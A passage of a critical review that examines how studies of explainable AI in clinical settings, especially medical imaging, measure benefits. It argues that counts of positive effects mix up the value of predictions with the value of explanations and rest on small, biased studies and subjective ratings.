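
### When the comparison is with no AI

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found more favourable results in medical imaging. Of the 34 studies in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 reported a positive effect on clinical decisions, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

But the review allowed the baseline for this count to be either AI without an explanation or no AI at all. In the second case, any benefit from the prediction is counted as a benefit of the explanation. The main text does not give the number of positive results that used each baseline, so far fewer than 23 could support explanations themselves.

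In a study by Jin and colleagues (2024), 35 neurosurgeons assessed brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a heatmap explained the prediction. Ud Din and colleagues cite the increase from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect, although 5.2 of those 6 percentage points came with the prediction alone. They acknowledge elsewhere that the further 0.8 points with the heatmap were not significant, and that 31% of the changes the heatmap prompted were wrong.

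The same problem can affect ensembles. Gambetti and colleagues describe a test of MyRiskSurgery, which uses random forests and other models to predict complications after surgery and displays the three features that contributed most. Physicians' classification of patients by risk improved by 12% for one complication and 16% for another. If the baseline was the physicians' own judgement, as seems likely, the risk score alone could account for the whole improvement.

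Some of the 34 imaging studies measured how often clinicians agreed with the AI, but an increase in agreement doesn't show that their decisions got better.

The studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of them as having a high risk of bias and only eight as having a low risk. Their scheme automatically gave a high rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians, so the rating partly measures size. Among the eight low-risk studies, the review describes effects on diagnosis for three:

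- The neurosurgeons gained nothing significant from the heatmap.
- In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, adding more detailed explanations lowered accuracy compared with the simplest display.
- In an emergency department, 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses when they saw predictions with heatmaps.

These three results fit the meta-analysis better than the count of 23 out of 34 does. The emergency department study had no group with predictions alone, so it can't show whether the heatmaps or the predictions failed to persuade the physicians.

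### Better ratings than results

Ud Din and colleagues counted effects on clinicians' opinions separately from effects on their decisions:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The results are best for usefulness, which researchers usually measured by asking clinicians for their opinions. They are worst for safety, but only six studies assessed it, too few for a reliable percentage. The review counts two of the six as negative, including the Pavia study by Bergomi and colleagues.

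Jackson and colleagues found a much less consistent effect on trust. In the ten studies of attitudes they reviewed, explanations increased trust or related attitudes in four, decreased them in three and made no difference in the others. The reviews may differ partly because Jackson and colleagues included only studies that compared conditions or groups. The imaging review also accepted surveys in which clinicians rated a system with explanations, so high ratings could count as a positive effect even when nobody rated the system without them. Some of the decreases that Jackson and colleagues report occurred when the explanation accompanied wrong advice, where less trust is a good result.

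Ud Din and colleagues suggest that examples and counterfactuals are more promising than heatmaps and other attributions. Haag's comparison of explanation types does not support this. The strongest study behind the claim tested 118 people without medical expertise and measured their trust, understanding and satisfaction, not whether clinicians made better diagnoses. Those 118 people are about 14% of the 861 participants the review describes as clinicians.

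Tree ensembles are more common in the survey by Gambetti and colleagues, where they appear in 13 of the 31 evaluations. Clinicians' perceptions were positive in 20 evaluations and neutral in the other 11, but perceptions can improve without decisions changing. In one study, LIME explanations of a random forest that predicted a dangerous heart rhythm made clinicians more confident but did not change their decisions.

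The survey also gives details missing from the abstract of the experiment on blood orders before surgery. The recommendations came from a boosted model, and a SHAP chart showed the three features that contributed most. The clinical explanation appeared alongside this chart, so the increase in acceptance shows the effect of adding the explanation to the chart, not the effect of the explanation alone.
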